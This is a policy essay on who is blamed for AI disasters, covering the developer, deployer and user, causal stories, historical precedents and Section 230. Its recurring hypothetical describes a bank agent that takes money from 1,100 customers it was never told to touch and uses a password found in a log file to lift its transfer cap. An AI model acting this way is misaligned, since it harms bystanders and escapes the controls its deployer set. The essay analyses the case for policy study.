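# Who is blamed for an AI disaster: the model's developer, the deployer or the user

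## Actors, kinds of AI disaster and targets for regulation

When an artificial intelligence system does serious damage, several organisations and people have usually contributed. One company trained the model, the software that turns an instruction into text or actions. Another company, or another department of the same one, built the model into a product, and a user then typed a request. Politicians, courts and newspapers have to decide which of them to hold responsible, and their choice suggests which laws to pass. A government that blames the user will tend to restrict who may use AI. If it blames the product, it will consider regulating products. If it blames the model, it may restrict the training of the next one, which most directly affects how fast the technology advances. The political scientist Deborah Stone calls an account of what caused a harm, and so who must answer for it, a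 causal story.

The developer is the company that trains a model and decides its safeguards. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model into a product or workflow and grants it data, tools and permissions. The user gives the system its instructions. One company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the product.

Blame is hardest to place when the system is an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, describes them as systems that can plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. An agent can make a payment itself, for example, while a chatbot can only give bad advice about one.

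### A theft at an invented bank

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, and sells access to it. A bank builds the model into an agent that helps its operations staff move customers' money. The bank lets the agent pay out of any customer account, caps its transfers at $500,000 a day, and requires human approval only for single transfers over $10,000.

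One evening a contractor with a valid login, intending to steal $2 million, tells the agent to move that amount from dormant accounts to an account abroad by morning. The agent empties the bank's forty dormant accounts, which hold only $300,000, and then takes money from ordinary customers' accounts. When it reaches the daily cap, it finds an administrator's password in a log file and uses it to lift the cap. By morning it has sent the full $2 million, including $1.7 million from the accounts of 1,100 customers whom the contractor never mentioned. Every transfer is under $10,000, so no employee sees a request for approval.

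The developer controlled what the model could do and what it would refuse. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) assigns architecture, training data, fine-tuning and safety constraints to the developer. In this case, the developer had made a model that could recognise a password and use it, but the model's safety training did not catch a theft in progress. The developer could not see the bank's log files and did not know about the contractor.

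The bank controlled what the agent could do. According to IMDA, a deployer chooses the agent's tools, its permissions on those tools, when a person must approve an action, and what is logged. For risky actions, IMDA prefers rules built into the surrounding software to rules in the agent's written instructions, because an agent can disregard an instruction but cannot call a tool that the system withholds. The bank was right to put its cap in software, but it left the key unsecured. A real bank might share these choices with the platform providers, tool providers and app developers that IMDA places between the model developer and the deployer.

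The contractor controlled the wording and purpose of the request. The 1,100 customers had no control, and some may not have known that their bank had an agent.

No single person gave the agent the goal of taking their money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for agents, traces an agent's goals to six sources: the training data, the examples and rewards of alignment training, further training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, and the environment. Training on checkable tasks teaches a model to abandon approaches that fail, try others and persist until it reaches its objective. Developers want this habit because it makes agents useful, but at the bank it led the agent to exceed the cap.

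### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026, a Perspective in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) gives the fullest scheme for dividing responsibility in such a case. Hilbert argues that human choices shape a machine-learning system at five layers, numbered 0 to 4, and that an identifiable person or company makes the choices at each.

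| Layer | Who acts, according to Hilbert | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors, developer | A reward for finishing long tasks |
| 1. Training and alignment | Developer | Data and feedback that taught the model persistence, and taught it to refuse some requests |
| 2. Deployment | Provider, deployer | Payment rights over every account, the cap, the $10,000 threshold, the stray password |
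| 3. Instructions | User | "$2 million by morning" |
| 4. Continuing care | Users, operators | Nobody watched the transfers overnight |

Responsibility for layer 4 is less settled than the table suggests. Hilbert assigns it to users and operators in his own table, but elsewhere in the article he says companies have a duty to monitor their systems after release and respond to harms. On that reading, the developer also has some responsibility at layer 4, for instance if other customers had already reported agents that picked up stray passwords.

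Hilbert grades responsibility by how specific each party's intention was. He compares a model to a die. The maker of a die with only one face knows what will come up. The maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the spread of outcomes but not the result of any roll, and a language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. If a rare series of rolls causes harm, the maker is responsible for having designed a die that could produce it, though a clear warning may shift responsibility to the person who keeps rolling. So for Hilbert, the developer of the bank's model can be responsible without having intended the robbery of 1,100 people. That depends on whether robbery of that general sort was a foreseeable risk of the design, and whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced it.

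One objection is that tracing every outcome back to a human choice makes everyone somewhat responsible without settling how much. *How to Count AIs* adds that no human will know an agent's precise goals, even in the best case. Hilbert accepts part of this, and his list of gaps in current law includes the division of shares among many companies and the difficulty of proving fault inside an opaque model. But he insists that human intention, however diluted, is always present unless a system can rewrite all its own objectives without human input, and he holds that no such system exists. He discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, so he is not a disinterested party on whether companies should pay. The layers are useful for showing who decided what, even to readers who reject his conclusions about liability.

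### Three kinds of disaster, and the rule each suggests

Malicious use is harm that a person deliberately causes using an AI system. An integration failure is harm caused by how a company built a model into a product, including its permissions, checks and setting. Unauthorised agent action is harm caused by steps that an agent chose itself and that fell outside its instructions or permitted scope. The facts of the bank theft fit all three definitions.

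If the case is described as malicious use, it is an ordinary crime committed with a new tool. A dishonest contractor got $2 million by asking an AI model for it. The natural remedy is an access limit, a rule on who may use a model or which of its functions they may use. Lawmakers who see the case this way will ask for identity checks, account monitoring, and payment functions restricted to vetted staff.

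An auditor would ask why one piece of software could pay out of every account in the bank, and why the approval rule checked single transfers but never the night's total. IMDA counts payments among the irreversible actions that should wait for a human decision. It also describes how Dayos, a business-automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review is realistic, and doesn't let its agent handle the riskiest tenth, which includes any change to permissions. By that standard the bank was careless, and the remedy would be a deployment limit, which is a rule on releasing a model or on the products and settings in which it may run. A regulator might bar agents from moving customers' money until the bank has passed an inspection.

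In the version that would probably lead the news, the agent overrode both the contractor's choice of dormant accounts and the bank's cap. Of the money lost, 85% came from people no human had chosen to rob. If developers cannot keep a model this strong within its bounds, building a stronger one seems reckless. This is the argument for a training limit, a rule that restricts, delays or forbids the training of more capable models.

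The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort mainly by who has bad intent: the user in misuse, and the AI system in misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Their other categories are mistakes, where the system does not know that its outputs will do harm, and structural risks, which arise among many parties, none of them solely at fault. Neither scheme has a separate class for the deployer's choices, and this omission can distort blame. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the international report's 2025 edition, objected to its framing of malfunctions around what users intend. Lay users often cannot spot a malfunction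 that developers and deployers could foresee, so this framing can leave users as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a system that others designed.

### Why the pairing is loose

Shah and colleagues warn that their areas overlap and that many real cases will mix them. The remedies overlap too. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse by intent, much as above, but its possible responses go well beyond checks on users. They include filters on a model's output, training that leaves a model bad at dangerous tasks, and controls on the computing power that developers need. A sufficiently frightening crime could therefore lead to limits on training even if no AI had gone rogue. Anderljung and Hazell caution that such restrictions may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, so they reserve them for cases where the potential harm is high, other measures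 fall short and a targeted restriction exists.

Unauthorised agent action is just as hard to classify. In the case of the stray password, one expert may blame the model's capability, since a weaker model would have stopped at the cap. Another will blame its training, because the developer rewarded finishing the job and did too little to teach the model when to give up. A security engineer will blame poor containment, because the password should not have been written to a log file. Only the capability explanation directly supports a limit on stronger models. The training explanation might support better methods or tests before release, and the containment explanation might support tighter rules for deployers. For this reason, Shah and colleagues plan for misalignment by trying to train a model that behaves and also surrounding it with access controls and monitoring, as a company would an employee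 it does not trust.

Measures that prevent one kind of disaster can also make another more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. In the bank case, an agent that followed its user's instructions exactly would have left the 1,100 customers alone, but it would still have given the contractor $300,000 from the dormant accounts.

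### Cause, fault, liability and blame

People who argue about a case like this are often answering different questions.

What would have prevented the harm is a question of fact, and it can have several correct answers. If the model had refused the request, the bank would have lost nothing. If the password had been out of reach, the cap would have limited the loss to $500,000. A human check on the night's total might have stopped the losses early, although IMDA cautions that people who approve requests all day grow tired and start to trust the machine. Identity checks on users, which seem the obvious remedy when the case is told as a crime, would not have helped because the contractor was who he said he was.

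Moral fault depends on what each party meant, knew or ought to have known. The agent is a cause of the loss but a poor candidate for fault. A paper summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the usual reason: a machine can at best report the causes of what it did and cannot justify it, so a human has to give the moral account. To grade the humans' fault, Hilbert borrows criminal law's levels of purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The contractor acted with purpose, the most serious level. If nobody had noticed the password, the bank was negligent, which the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab explains as a failure to take care. If its security team had seen the password and done nothing, the bank showed reckless disregard, which means ignoring a known risk. The developer's level of fault likewise depends on what its own tests had shown.

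Legal liability concerns who must pay or face punishment under current law, which is not always the party at fault. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay even if it was not careless. When several parties cause a harm that cannot be divided among them, joint and several liability lets the victims collect the whole sum from any one of them. If the contractor has vanished with the money, the customers' lawyers will pursue the bank and perhaps the developer, regardless of who behaved worst. Victims can sometimes be paid even without proof of cause. Hilbert notes that the American vaccine-injury fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine did the harm. Much of this is unsettled for AI. David McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, reports that legal experts think liability is clear in some cases, but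 that courts have not fully tested how existing law applies, especially where intent and knowledge are hard to prove.

Political blame follows looser rules than legal liability. A court can split a loss three ways after years of evidence, but a senator promoting a bill needs a single culprit within days. McCabe describes how, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others had hacked companies and interfered with government websites, an unlikely coalition formed within weeks to demand that AI companies be held legally responsible when their systems "go rogue". That phrase can weaken the demand. An article on the research site AIhub argues that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws scrutiny away from the human decisions in every training run, permission and deployment. At the bank, talk of a rogue agent would suit both the executive who approved the permissions and anyone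 who wanted to stop the training of the next model.

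## Accounts of cause after disasters before AI

Much of the research on how politicians settle on a single culprit starts from Deborah Stone's *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989). Stone argues that a bad condition becomes a political problem only when people come to believe that human action could change it. For example, a town may accept flooding as bad luck for years, until an engineer shows that the county neglected the dam.

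### Stone's four stories

Stone sorts accounts of cause by two questions: whether somebody guided the action that led to the harm, and whether somebody intended the result.

| | Somebody intended the consequences | Nobody intended the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Guided action | Intentional: an assault, a conspiracy that works | Inadvertent: side effects, carelessness, neglect |
| Unguided action | Mechanical: a machine or a subordinate carries out somebody else's will | Accidental: weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok |

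*Developing Causal Stories*, a section of an open textbook on public administration, gives fires and hurricanes as examples of accident. Its example of intent is cigarette makers who kept selling cigarettes after they had evidence of the harm. Its example of inadvertence is the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001. Congress meant the Act to close achievement gaps between American pupils, but it led schools to teach to the test.

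Mechanical causes are things without a will of their own that are, in Stone's words, "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences". They include people who act like machines, such as an official who applies a rule to the letter. The textbook also gives Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018 as an example. Human error set off the alert, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system.

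In a political fight, the strongest accusation is that someone intended the harm, and the strongest defence is that it was an accident. The other two causal stories are fallback positions. Stone's example of carelessness is workplace injuries, for which management can blame workers for skipping precautions and workers can blame management for skimping on them.

The explanation given for a problem can move between Stone's categories over time. *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of newspaper coverage, found that soon after the measles vaccine arrived, reporters treated the disease as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they blamed inadvertence, by parents who did not understand the vaccine or politicians who did not realise that budget cuts would spread disease. Finally they blamed people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone had linked inadvertence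 with liberal explanations and intent with conservative ones, so the coverage became more conservative. Vaccination policy meanwhile became more liberal, with a larger federal role and more power for local authorities to require vaccination, which is evidence against the idea that the dominant story dictates the law.

Still, Stone claims that a winning story has considerable effects. It assigns responsibility, so that someone has to stop an activity, change how they do it, pay the victims or face punishment. It can protect or challenge the existing social order. It also gives authority to people who claim to know the remedy, and makes allies of people who discover that the same culprit harmed them all.

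If people blamed the theft at the invented bank on a dishonest contractor, the police and companies that sell identity checks would get more work. If they blamed careless permissions, bank examiners would. If they blamed the model, they would turn for a remedy to AI safety researchers and officials who want to license large training runs. The bank's customers might then campaign beside people who feared advanced AI long before the theft.

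Stone also recognises accounts that attribute harm to a whole system with many contributors. She thinks these do badly in politics because they offer no single point at which anyone could take control. Hilbert's five layers of responsibility are one such account, and would probably be more useful to a judge than to a political candidate.

### The bank theft in the grid

If the theft is described as malicious use, the contractor's story is intentional, because he wanted the money. The developer and the bank also acted deliberately, but neither wanted a theft, so their stories are inadvertent. The model is a mechanical cause because it carried out the contractor's will. Stone's grid classifies one actor's conduct at a time, so it cannot settle the main dispute after an AI crime, which will be over whose conduct matters most.

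The agent's own steps fit Stone's categories less well. No human guided it past the transfer cap, and neither company wanted the result, so the event counts as an accident, in the same cell as an earthquake. A developer's lawyers would welcome that classification. But the agent, unlike an earthquake, had an objective. Stone's phrase "trained by humans" fits the agent's persistence, but not the robbery of 1,100 customers, which nobody trained it to commit. Calling the agent a rogue AI puts it in the intentional cell, where Stone expected to find people.

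Harm can look more intentional when a company knew of the risk. Stone describes how critics use the idea of a calculated risk to argue that if a company can estimate how many people its product will hurt and sells it anyway, the injuries start to look like a choice. A developer whose own tests had shown agents picking up stray passwords would find it hard to call the resulting harm an accident.

### Focusing events

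Legislatures never take up most harmful conditions, however persuasive the account of their cause. In his 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda in Washington, the political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for something that pushes a problem up the agenda. He included disasters, symbols that catch on, and politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term to events that happen at a particular time and place. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a specific community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time.

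Public attention soon fades, so campaigners for change hurry to link their proposal to the disaster, while its opponents try to delay until people start asking what it would cost.

Birkland originally assumed that a disaster would make its causes clear and so narrow the debate. He largely withdraws that assumption in the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). He argues that large events become symbols, and that groups then give the symbol whatever meaning supports the remedy they already wanted.

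His main example is 11 September 2001. The hijackers succeeded for two fairly simple reasons. They got weapons past airport checkpoints, and the cockpit doors did not keep them out. Congress addressed both problems, but the attacks also revived a wide range of older proposals on aviation security, including better bomb detection and checks on airport staff, most of which specialists had discussed for years. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened powers of investigation and prosecution, drew heavily on a longstanding wish list of the political right. Congress passed it more than a year before setting up a commission to find out what had gone wrong.

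If AI follows this pattern, the bills already circulating before a disaster will predict the response better than the disaster's technical facts. The evidence is three American cases from Birkland's own earlier research, which show that the pattern occurs but give little indication of how often.

One of the three, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, is a warning against assuming that an accident caused what followed it. Birkland cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who concluded that civilian nuclear power was for practical purposes dead by 1974, although many people believe the accident destroyed the American nuclear industry. The accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one, so the industry could present it to Congress as a success for its back-up systems.

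### Columbine in the news and in Congress

In April 1999 two students attacked Columbine High School in Colorado. Lawrence and Birkland (2004), in *Guns, Hollywood, and School Safety*, compared the news coverage with what Congress worked on afterwards. The press and Congress both paid attention to gun control, but they differed substantially on what other kind of problem the shooting represented and how to address it. Prominent politicians added to the difference by steering reporters towards story lines that didn't match the legislation.

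Birkland's 2019 paper describes the same body of research differently. It lists causes people offered after the shooting, including easy access to guns, violent entertainment, lax parenting, communities that neglected their young, and underfunded prevention programmes. It then says that the stories in the news and in the *Congressional Record*, the official transcript of debates, did not differ much. The two versions are hard to reconcile. Part of the explanation may be that members of Congress spoke about much the same causes as journalists did, but their bills focused on other causes.

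According to Birkland, Congress passed laws to punish school shooters more harshly and to spend more on security and violence prevention. The Constitution made it hard for Congress to restrict films or video games, and local authorities ran the schools. Gun control was the one subject that the press and Congress had in common. The Senate voted for background checks at gun shows, but the measure never became law.

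Kupchik, Brent and Mowen found that the rival proposals made after the 2012 shooting at a primary school in Newtown, Connecticut, all continued a two-decade build-up of school security. Legislatures tend to use tools they already have. After a crime committed with AI, a law imposing longer sentences on users is easy to write, whatever the investigation finds about the model.

### From careless drivers to unsafe cars

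For much of the twentieth century, American safety campaigns blamed car crashes on drivers. Campaigners joked about "the nut behind the wheel" and called for education, policing and better roads. The blame was partly justified, because drivers did speed, drive drunk and fall asleep. In Stone's terms, this was a story of inadvertence in which the driver, as the car's user, was the careless party.

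The evidence against this story came from people who studied injuries instead of crashes. In 1942 Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot, published a study of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He found that survival depended heavily on whether what they hit gave way and spread the force. His research group at Cornell later collected police and medical records of car crashes. The data showed that people were thrown out when doors burst open, and that rigid steering columns and hard dashboards were killing occupants.

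A careless driver might be to blame for the first collision, when the car hit a tree. But the second collision, when the driver's chest hit the steering column, depended on choices the manufacturer had made years earlier, so the driver could be only one of the causes of a death.

Much of the research had been available for a decade without changing the law when Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. Senator Abraham Ribicoff was already holding hearings on car safety. Then it came out that General Motors had hired private detectives to look into Nader's life, and in March 1966 the company's president apologised to him in front of Ribicoff's subcommittee. The episode brought Nader's argument plenty of television coverage and cast General Motors as the villain. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966,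 and federal standards for new cars took effect at the start of 1968.

Courts changed their position over the same few years. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer had no duty to make a car safe in a collision, because collisions were not part of the car's intended purpose. Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, another federal appeals court held that collisions were foreseeable and that manufacturers had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries. The two courts disagreed about whether a company is responsible for a use of its product that it did not want but could easily predict, which is also the central dispute about AI misuse.

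Nader's account of car design prevailed and was right in general, but its best-known example was doubtful. He said the Chevrolet Corvair was prone to spin or roll over, but in 1972 the new federal safety agency reported that early Corvairs handled no worse than comparable cars of their time. The government also still treated drivers as part of the problem. On the same day in 1966 that Johnson signed the car safety law, he signed a second law that pushed the states to improve driver education and licensing.

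The remedy was also milder than the accusation. After hearing that manufacturers were selling needlessly deadly cars, Congress set standards for belts, steering columns and other parts, but it did not stop anyone from designing a faster car. The AI equivalent would be to blame the developer for a disaster and respond by limiting deployment.

### Chernobyl, 1986 and 1992

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were running a safety test on the fourth reactor when it exploded. That August, Soviet scientists presented their account at a meeting in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, based its first report, INSAG-1 (1986), on that account. INSAG-1 mentioned weaknesses in the reactor but blamed the accident mainly on operators' repeated rule violations. In 1987 a Soviet court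 gave ten-year sentences to the plant's director, its chief engineer and the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test.

INSAG-7, which the same group published in 1992, shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design, and to two flaws in particular. The first was that the nuclear reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam, so overheating could feed on itself. The second was in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Each rod had a graphite section below the absorbing part. If the rods were almost fully raised, as they were that night, lowering them meant that graphite first displaced water at the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the shutdown system increased the power for a few seconds. The reactor blew up within seconds of the operators pressing the emergency shutdown button.

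INSAG had changed its view because of new evidence. In 1991, a Soviet state commission had reported on how the design fell short of Soviet safety rules. By then it was also clear that start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed the control-rod effect in 1983. The designers had told other plants about it and promised changes, but did not make them. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, the instructions of the time did not forbid running the reactor at low power for long periods or running all eight of its main pumps at once.

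INSAG-7 still faulted the operators for running the test in a condition that nobody had analysed, with too few control rods in the core. But their manuals had not explained that the number of rods was critical to a safe shutdown. The report also found a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. Stone thinks politics handles many-sided causes like this badly.

Soviet engineers began altering the control rods and fuel of the remaining reactors soon after the Chernobyl accident, before the official account of its cause had changed and while prosecutors were preparing their case against the plant's staff. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in November 1987, when the leading expert account, from INSAG, still blamed Soviet operators. Italy closed all its nuclear plants, though none had the Chernobyl design. A public that is frightened enough may reject a whole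 technology while experts still disagree about the cause of an accident.

### When a story prevails

Researchers who study "blame games" look at how officials and organisations pass responsibility around after a failure. In *Blame Games*, a review chapter, Resodihardjo (2023) reports that blame tends to fall on someone at the operating level when people see the event as a one-off, and on the leadership when they see it as a sign of a wider failure. Repeated failures also draw more blame, because the organisation could have learned from the first. A bank manager might therefore lose his job over a single theft by an AI agent, but if agents using the same model stole from five banks, a committee would probably question the developer's chief executive.

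The choice of investigator can decide much of an inquiry's outcome before it starts. Resodihardjo points out that an inquiry's terms of reference determine which actors it examines. When INSAG reviewed the Chernobyl accident in 1986, it had little evidence beyond what the Soviet delegation brought to Vienna, and the Soviet institutes that understood the reactor best had also designed it. The operators could not run their own experiments to test the Soviet account. Car crash researchers had much better access to independent evidence, because manufacturers did not control the wrecked cars, police files or hospital records.

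AI is closer to the Chernobyl case in this respect. A developer holds the training records and many of the internal test results, and a deployer holds the logs of what its agent did. A user may have only a copy of the conversation. Unless an outside investigator can demand the companies' records, the first detailed account of an AI disaster will probably come from a company with a stake in it.

Organisation also matters. After the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified to Congress more often than before and named the spill in their testimony. Birkland found that oil companies testified less and spoke about oil spills in general. In the car case, the people dying on the roads had no organisation of their own until Nader and a Senate subcommittee took up their cause.

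Stone adds that a story is more likely to succeed when its supporters are prominent, it matches values people already hold, and its remedy takes little power or wealth from anyone. The last condition counts against training limits, because stopping the next frontier model would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal, while tighter identity checks on users would cost them little.

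Long chains of responsibility may also protect whoever is at the top from blame. Resodihardjo cites work by Tim Heinkelmann-Wild and Bernhard Zangl on the European Union, where so many actors share in making a policy that blame often falls on whoever carries it out. Governments sometimes deliberately set up a separate agency that can take the criticism later. A developer that sells its model through thousands of other companies has a similar buffer, even if it didn't plan one, and by analogy the deployer would take much of the blame. But Resodihardjo notes that the idea still needs testing outside the EU, and a company buying software is not much like a ministry carrying out a directive.

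National institutions and the type of issue may also change the result. *Policy Controversies and Political Blame Games* (Hinterleitner, 2020) compares fifteen such fights in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. It examines how parties deal with one another, how each country holds officials to account, how much an issue matters to the public and how close it is to people's own lives. An AI agent that empties savings accounts is closer to people's lives than an abstract risk from future models, but the dispute over the same theft could still end differently in Switzerland and the United States.

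This history can't reliably predict who will be blamed for a future disaster, because the cases aren't a fair sample. Car safety and Chernobyl are famous partly because blame moved from the operator to the designer. A fair sample would also include disasters in which the operators were at fault, or in which a wrong first account persisted. Birkland concedes that research on focusing events has a similar problem, because researchers can judge how much an event focused attention only by watching what happened afterwards.

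Looking for someone to blame can also make it harder to find out what went wrong. Resodihardjo describes a conflict between accountability and learning from a crisis, since staff who expect to lose their jobs are less willing to explain what happened. After an AI disaster, the engineers who know why the model behaved as it did will often work for a company trying to avoid blame.

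## Section 230 as a precedent for AI developers

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 limits in advance whom some victims can hold responsible. If a user posts a lie on a website, the person it injures can usually sue the user but not the site. Some AI developers would like similar protection from lawsuits, and some senators want to ensure they never get it.

### The Prodigy ruling and the 1996 law

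In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier contrasts phone companies, which carry whatever their customers say and aren't liable for it, with newspapers, which choose what they print and are liable for it. Bookshops came in between, because they were liable for a libel on their shelves only if they knew or should have known about it.

Early online services were hard to place. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe as a kind of bookshop, because it did not review what appeared in its forums, and CompuServe won. Its rival Prodigy wanted a family audience, so it screened messages for offensive words and appointed board leaders who could delete posts. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud. Stratton sued, and in May 1995 a New York judge held that Prodigy's efforts to control content had made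 it a publisher, liable for what its users wrote. (The user had a point. Two of Stratton's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

Prodigy would have been safer from liability if it had never moderated its message boards. Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 to remove that penalty for moderating.

Section 230's central sentence, subsection (c)(1), covers any provider or user of an "interactive computer service", which includes nearly every website and app. Courts may not treat these providers and users "as the publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. To use this defense, a defendant must show that it runs or uses an online service, that the claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker, and that someone else supplied the information.

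Most disputes about AI concern the last requirement. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", a website and its user can both be content providers for the same post, and a site that helped develop unlawful material loses its protection for it. The law also does not protect against some claims, including federal criminal charges and intellectual property suits.

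### How courts widened the shield, then narrowed it

Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit against America Online (AOL) showed how far Section 230's protection reached. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the attack and listed the phone number of Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Within a week he was getting an abusive call roughly every two minutes. AOL removed the first post after he complained, but more appeared, and he sued the company for acting too slowly.

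In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Zeran argued that AOL, once warned about false advertisements a user had posted, was liable like a bookshop that knows it is selling a libel. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that a bookshop's liability is a form of publisher's liability, which Section 230 rules out. The court also feared that if a warning made services liable, they would delete anything that drew a complaint. After *Zeran*, a site could leave up a post it knew to be false without being liable for it. Zeran never identified the person who had posted the advertisements, so he could not sue that person either.

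The most important limit on Section 230 immunity came in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and their preferences on the same points. Housing groups said this broke anti-discrimination law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the site had helped to develop the answers by requiring them, so it was not immune for them. The court's test was whether a site contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site kept its immunity for a blank box where users could write anything. It eventually won the case in 2012, when the court decided that housing law did not cover the choice of a flatmate.

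In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same court avoided the question of who wrote the content. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed, and many users believed Snap would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour. Three young men died in a crash after their car had exceeded that speed. The parents of two of them sued over the filter's design, and the court said that the duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from publishing.

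*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover it. In 2025, the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did cover Facebook's algorithm.

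The design argument has had more success. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for features that harmed a child. The judge upheld the verdict in June because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design did harm regardless of its content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. In April, Massachusetts's highest court allowed a similar suit by the state to proceed, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*.

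### A quoted page, a false summary and a bank transfer

Suppose somebody asks an AI search assistant about a local builder, and the assistant accurately quotes a newspaper's false report that he has a fraud conviction. The newspaper supplied the information, and a libel suit would treat the assistant's operator as a publisher. Under *Zeran*, the operator should win even if the builder has already complained. *Anderson* might help the builder if the operator had pushed the article to people who never searched for it.

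The newspaper might correctly report that the builder gave evidence at a fraud trial, and the assistant might then write that he was convicted. Immunity should fail under the *Roommates.com* test, because the model itself added the claim that makes the sentence libellous. A faithful paraphrase of a false article is a harder case, because the false claim came from the newspaper even though the assistant chose the words.

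The third output is an action, such as the transfers in the bank theft. Moving money out of an account isn't publishing. The bank's customers would complain that two companies had built and connected an unsafe system, which resembles the claim against Snap. Section 230 should therefore give either company little protection, though it might matter if an agent caused harm by posting something a user had written.

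Courts will need another way to attribute an agent's actions. In a summer 2026 ruling on the federal hacking law, the Ninth Circuit said that the one "accessing" a computer is always a person, never the AI agent. Techdirt, a technology policy site, points out that the ruling doesn't settle which person. Schneier argues that the law should treat an agent as acting for whoever deploys it, just as a human employee acts for an employer. At the bank, the deployer would then be responsible for the transfers.

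### Who creates a generated answer

One argument for holding a developer responsible for its model's text is that the product's value lies in writing something new. According to an article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, a chatbot that only copied text from other websites would be redundant, since a search engine already does that. A company that sells new text will struggle to claim that all of it came from somebody else.

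Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* recalls that Cox, who wrote the law with Wyden, said in 2023 that a service has immunity only if it did not help create the content, so Section 230 will be no defence when ChatGPT writes something unlawful. Wyden took the same position that year. Their views are some evidence of what the law was for, but judges apply the words Congress passed in 1996, and neither man was thinking about language models when he wrote them.

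Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that Section 230 does not protect content such as poetry and polemics generated by AI, GZERO Media notes. He reasoned that generating such content goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting what others have written. He was speaking in February 2023 during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos, and he asked the lawyer to assume he was right so that he could ask about recommendations. The Supreme Court decided the case three months later without interpreting Section 230, so his remark is only a hint from one judge and is not binding.

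Supporters of immunity reply that other people supply nearly everything specific about an answer. A user writes the prompt, and websites or training documents provide the material. The American Action Forum, a think tank, summarises the case for immunity as being that the developer did not create the particular content. A developer can also say that its model only remixes what it found. The *Daily Journal* article argues that this defence should fail where a plaintiff can prove that the false statement did not exist anywhere before the model produced it.

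That seems right for invented facts, but the reply has more force when the user supplies the unlawful part. If a user asks for a flyer calling a named neighbour a thief, the developer's model has added little of substance, and a court could compare it to a word processor. The comparison weakens as the model adds details, such as an invented claim that the neighbour stole a bicycle. Hilbert compares the developer to the maker of a many-sided die, which also fits here because the developer chose the range of possible answers but not this one. But Section 230 requires only that someone be at least partly responsible for developing the words, not that they intended those particular words.

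### American rulings on generated text

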